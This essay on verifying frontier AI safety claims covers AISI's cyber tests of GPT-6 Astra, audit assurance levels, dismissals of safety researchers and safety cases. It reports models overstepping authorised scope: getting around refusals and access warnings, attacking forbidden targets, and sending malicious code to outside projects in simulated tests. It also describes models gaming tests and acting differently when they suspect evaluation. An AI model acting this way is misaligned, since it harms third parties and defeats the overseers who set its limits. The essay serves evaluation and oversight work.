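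Testers who have access to a model with its classifiers off can check a claim that it is too weak to be dangerous, or see what it tries to do when nothing else stops it. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK institute AISI used this access to test whether OpenAI's models could break into a practice company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded. AISI warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on.

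This access is also risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in which AI agents had open internet access and some safety filters were off. The agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations." A developer therefore has good reason to be selective about who gets an unprotected model, even when the tester is a government.

Checking claims about what happens inside a company requires records and interviews. OpenAI says it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new safeguards, and that it is "fairly confident" its training put no significant direct pressure on what the model writes in its reasoning. The second claim matters because such pressure could teach a model to leave out evidence of misbehaviour. An auditor would need the training records, and probably conversations with the people who ran the training, because prompting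 the finished model can't settle that claim.

### The proposal for frontier AI audits

Brundage and colleagues argue in their January 2026 proposal that publishing more documents cannot by itself justify trust in the most capable systems. Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some details secret, and many of the details take expertise to interpret. Public documents also rarely give the exact conditions of a test, and readers can't tell whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. Outside tests only partly solve this, because developers negotiate each contract separately and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

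The proposed audits would cover the whole company. Auditors would examine misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. They would look at internal use as well as products on sale.

Auditors can take more or less on trust, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mainly draws conclusions about one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
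- **AAL-2** gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would leave still fewer assumptions unchecked.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving it about anything important.

The proposal treats the top two levels as not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to establish that the model it tested is the one customers use, that the logs are complete, and that no undeclared model is running on the company's computers. Even an honest mistake can defeat a check today, as the configuration fault in AISI's test of GPT-5.5 showed. Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and developers to fund research on these problems, and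 the leading companies to take part in early trials.

The deadlines announced for the White House Accord do not include a minimum level of access for the companies' auditors, so one company's audit could be much shallower than another's.

Under the proposal, auditors would also periodically review slow-changing matters such as governance, re-examine a system after a major release or serious incident, and use automated checks to catch changes in between. They would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire when those assumptions no longer held. The report would give the audit's scope, assurance level, reasoning and conclusions. The company could correct factual errors in the report but could not change its conclusions. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would get the full version, while the public might get a redacted one.

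### Objections to audits

An auditor may go easy on a company that pays it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and would standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also make people wait before moving between an AI company and an audit firm. These rules would help, but with only a handful of frontier developers to work for, an auditor would still have a strong reason to keep each one as a client.

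A stronger safeguard is the proposed "auditor of auditors," modelled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees the accountants of US public companies. If the new overseer could revoke the accreditation of lenient firms, auditors would have a reason not to go easy on their clients. The proposal also calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

Audits could also become a box-ticking exercise, in which companies learn to pass a fixed list of checks. Under the proposal, auditors can choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find a problem, and funders should pay for independent studies of audit quality. But two good auditors might then measure the same kind of safeguard differently, which would make it hard for a bank to compare reports on two developers.

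Because sensitive details might leak, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AI tools could summarise records that are too sensitive to share directly. Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies already trust financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers with secrets. The comparison is convincing for business secrets, but a leaked universal jailbreak could help criminals within hours, so an auditor would need very good security of its own.

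The shortage of experts is the hardest problem to solve quickly. Proposed remedies include accreditation, partnerships between specialist firms, automated checks and legal protection for good-faith testers. But many of the people who understand frontier systems best work for the developers, so the waiting period that protects independence would keep some of them out of auditing. The European Commission's evaluation unit is small, which suggests that it may also be hard to staff several audit firms.

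Some of the proposal's authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that test AI systems and might gain work from the proposal. That is a reason to want someone else to set the standards, though it doesn't make the proposal's case for outside access wrong.

### Does Astra respect boundaries better?

In its launch overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope." Twenty-five days later, AISI reported simulations in which Astra went out of bounds more often than Sol.

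OpenAI's evidence included three new tests, all run without the protections used in deployment. In one, after a second model refused to approve an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In another, the models encountered a warning or an access restriction during office work. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%.

The third test is the most similar to AISI's. OpenAI gave the models hacking challenges that were extremely hard or impossible, and hid an easier target in the surrounding test system. Attacking that target would have been cheating. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs, while Astra left it alone every time.

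*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's test for supply-chain attacks, which corrupt software that other people rely on. The researchers placed each model in a simulated hacking contest in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the computers and people that the tested model dealt with, so the attacks could not harm anyone. Astra went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for Sol. GPT-5.5 never did, but it was tested on fewer scenarios.

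| | OpenAI's hidden-target test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Extremely hard hacking challenges | Hard hacking challenges, after many failed attempts |
| Forbidden target | Services planted in the test system | Outside software projects on a simulated internet |
| Cyber classifiers | Off | Off |
| Sol went out of bounds | 55.4% | 6% |
| Astra went out of bounds | 0% | 29% |

AISI designed its scenarios to provoke this behaviour, so 29% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. The researchers also chose ten of the 100 scenarios because Astra had misbehaved most often in them during early testing. This could bias the comparison, but probably not by much. With five runs per scenario, Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of the 50 runs on those ten, and excluding them would lower its overall rate by only two or three percentage points.

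A more serious doubt is that Astra often noticed signs that it was in a simulation and sometimes gave them as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the behaviour and part of the gap between Astra and Sol. But Astra also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of the flaws it reported in the simulation did not exist. In one case, it called a 64-character string fake because it had miscounted the characters as 63.

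In an earlier version of the test, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%). AISI then made the simulation more realistic, and the rate rose to 29%. If Astra had attacked only because the targets looked fake, the rate should have fallen. But AISI also changed other parts of the test, so this is only weak evidence that the behaviour would carry over to real systems.

Suspicion could also have affected OpenAI's test, but in the opposite direction, because a model that suspects a trap has a reason to leave the hidden target alone. If it instead thinks outside targets are imaginary, it may see no harm in attacking them. OpenAI found that Astra often reasoned about whether the challenges were deliberately impossible.

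The two sets of figures are compatible, because a model can resist a shortcut inside a test and still attack an outside project. OpenAI's general claim is harder to defend, because AISI found a serious situation in which Astra stayed within its scope less often than Sol, and the overview mentions no such exception. OpenAI could have written that Astra respected boundaries more often in its own tests but that early outside tests had found attacks on third parties. The results may differ because Astra's training, which penalised cheating, taught it to avoid shortcuts better than to leave third parties alone, but neither test can show this.

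AISI's results also suggest that companies using Astra for security work should spell out the limits and have a person answer its requests for permission. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," full attacks in the ten most provocative scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. In those scenarios, Astra sent at least one request for permission in 82% of runs, which neither older model ever did. A human supervisor could have refused, but the test always returned an automated message telling the model to use its best judgement, and Astra treated that message as permission in 44% of runs.

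OpenAI does not appear to have replied directly to AISI's final report, published on 28 September. It had included AISI's early results in the system card, though not in the overview. On 9 September, before the final report came out, it added a warning about other settings to the card, which is a fair qualification. The card's change log for 29 September lists a new appendix on always-on agents powered by Astra but no change to the alignment section. The best defence of the launch comes from AISI, which thinks the missing classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

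### The dismissals and the dispute over METR

AISI could compare Astra's reasoning with its actions because OpenAI gave it access to both. An evaluator investigating an incident inside a company also needs staff willing to talk. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit, to investigate the July attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

In October, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and called this a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not publicly specify what the researchers had done.

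Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company gave him no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers wrote in their open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers warned that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

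Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a real policy in a way that frightens everyone else. The dismissals and OpenAI's statement aren't enough to establish whether the company punished honesty. Outsiders would also need to know what the researchers shared and which rule it broke.

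Whoever is right, an employee who knows only that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR may say less to the next evaluator. California's whistleblower protections might not help, because they don't cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR.

Rules about an auditor's finances would not have prevented this dispute. Before an investigation begins, the company and the evaluator could sign an agreement that lists the records staff may share, allows private interviews and bans retaliation for answers within those limits. An independent person could then rule on any alleged breach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published the same month, supported stronger public institutions to test models before release and back independent assessments. OpenAI would make that support more convincing by publishing its terms for staff contact with evaluators.

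### Safety cases

Even an auditor with excellent access needs a precise claim to check. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, it is hard to tell whether training just taught it to game the test.

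Developers could partly answer this by writing safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. A safety case typically has a main conclusion, divided into smaller claims with evidence for each, so that a critic can challenge a particular step.

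OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the same day as AISI's report, says companies should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star," because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines concern training rather than product launches, but the same method could support a launch claim.

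The Chinese business writer 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed review:

1. The training team explains how it will train the model to behave, contain it and monitor it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team must respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
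4. During training, the run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, the company puts a plan into effect to pause all affected training.

OpenAI's guidelines would give auditors enough access to verify the argument in a safety case, though the company was still introducing the process when it published them. The written dissent would be particularly useful because an auditor could see which objections the company knew about and how it answered them. However, everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The company promises to publish its findings after serious misalignment incidents, but not the safety cases themselves.

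A safety case for Astra might conclude that the model is acceptably unlikely to attack outsiders during authorised security work. It could rest on three claims: the model rarely tries, the classifiers block most attempts, and the monitor stops the rest. AISI's findings seriously weaken the claim that the model rarely tries. The conclusion might still hold, but it would then depend on the classifiers and monitor, so a sensible next test would be to repeat AISI's scenarios with both switched on.

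That test could also show whether the complete product had improved. In AISI's scenarios, Astra attempted full attacks nearly five times as often as Sol. For Astra to be no riskier than Sol in those scenarios, the share of attempts that get past its outer protections would have to be at most about a fifth of Sol's. This is possible, since OpenAI has strengthened those protections, but the published tests do not measure it. The layers may also fail together, since an attack that looks like ordinary programming could get past both the classifiers and the monitor.

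Safety cases are also limited when applied to general-purpose models. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers usually assess a system under defined conditions and for its intended use. Customers use a general model for almost anything, and people who write jailbreaks deliberately misuse it, so a case that the model is "safe" in general would need evidence about more situations than anyone could test. A developer can still write a useful case about one kind of misuse, as Anthropic roughly did in its ASL-3 report.

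### Matching claims to evidence

The table lists the minimum evidence needed to support some common launch claims, and the access a checker would need to obtain or confirm it.

| Launch claim | Least evidence that would support it | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Our strongest safeguards yet" | New attacks on the complete old and new systems, with refusal rates for harmless requests | Special accounts for both versions |
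| "Blocks 99% of attacks" | The number and source of the attacks, the exact version, and results after repeated, adaptive attempts | A special account that permits attacks |
| "No universal jailbreak found" | A definition fixed in advance, all testers' hours including failures, and tests of the final version | A special account, with feedback on what blocked each attempt |
| "Fewer needless refusals" | Results on real harmless work, separated by field, with all classifiers on | The public product |
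| "Resists prompt injection" | Repeated attacks by outsiders while the model uses realistic tools | The public product, with permission to test |
| "Better aligned" or "stays within scope" | New scenarios written by outsiders, run on the old and new models, with checks for test awareness | Classifiers off and reasoning visible; a second run with safeguards on for claims about the product |
| "Below our danger threshold" | Capability tests by skilled users, judged against a result fixed in advance | A model with its classifiers off and, where possible, no refusal training |
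| "We monitor internal use" | Complete logs, a sample of alerts and responses, and a list of exemptions | Internal records and staff interviews |
| "Our model weights are secure" | A stated type of attacker, a review of who has access, and attempted break-ins | Internal systems, records and staff |
| "Independently tested" | The tester's own report, including its access, time, funding, tested version and any limits on publication | The published report; the contract and internal records to confirm its independence |
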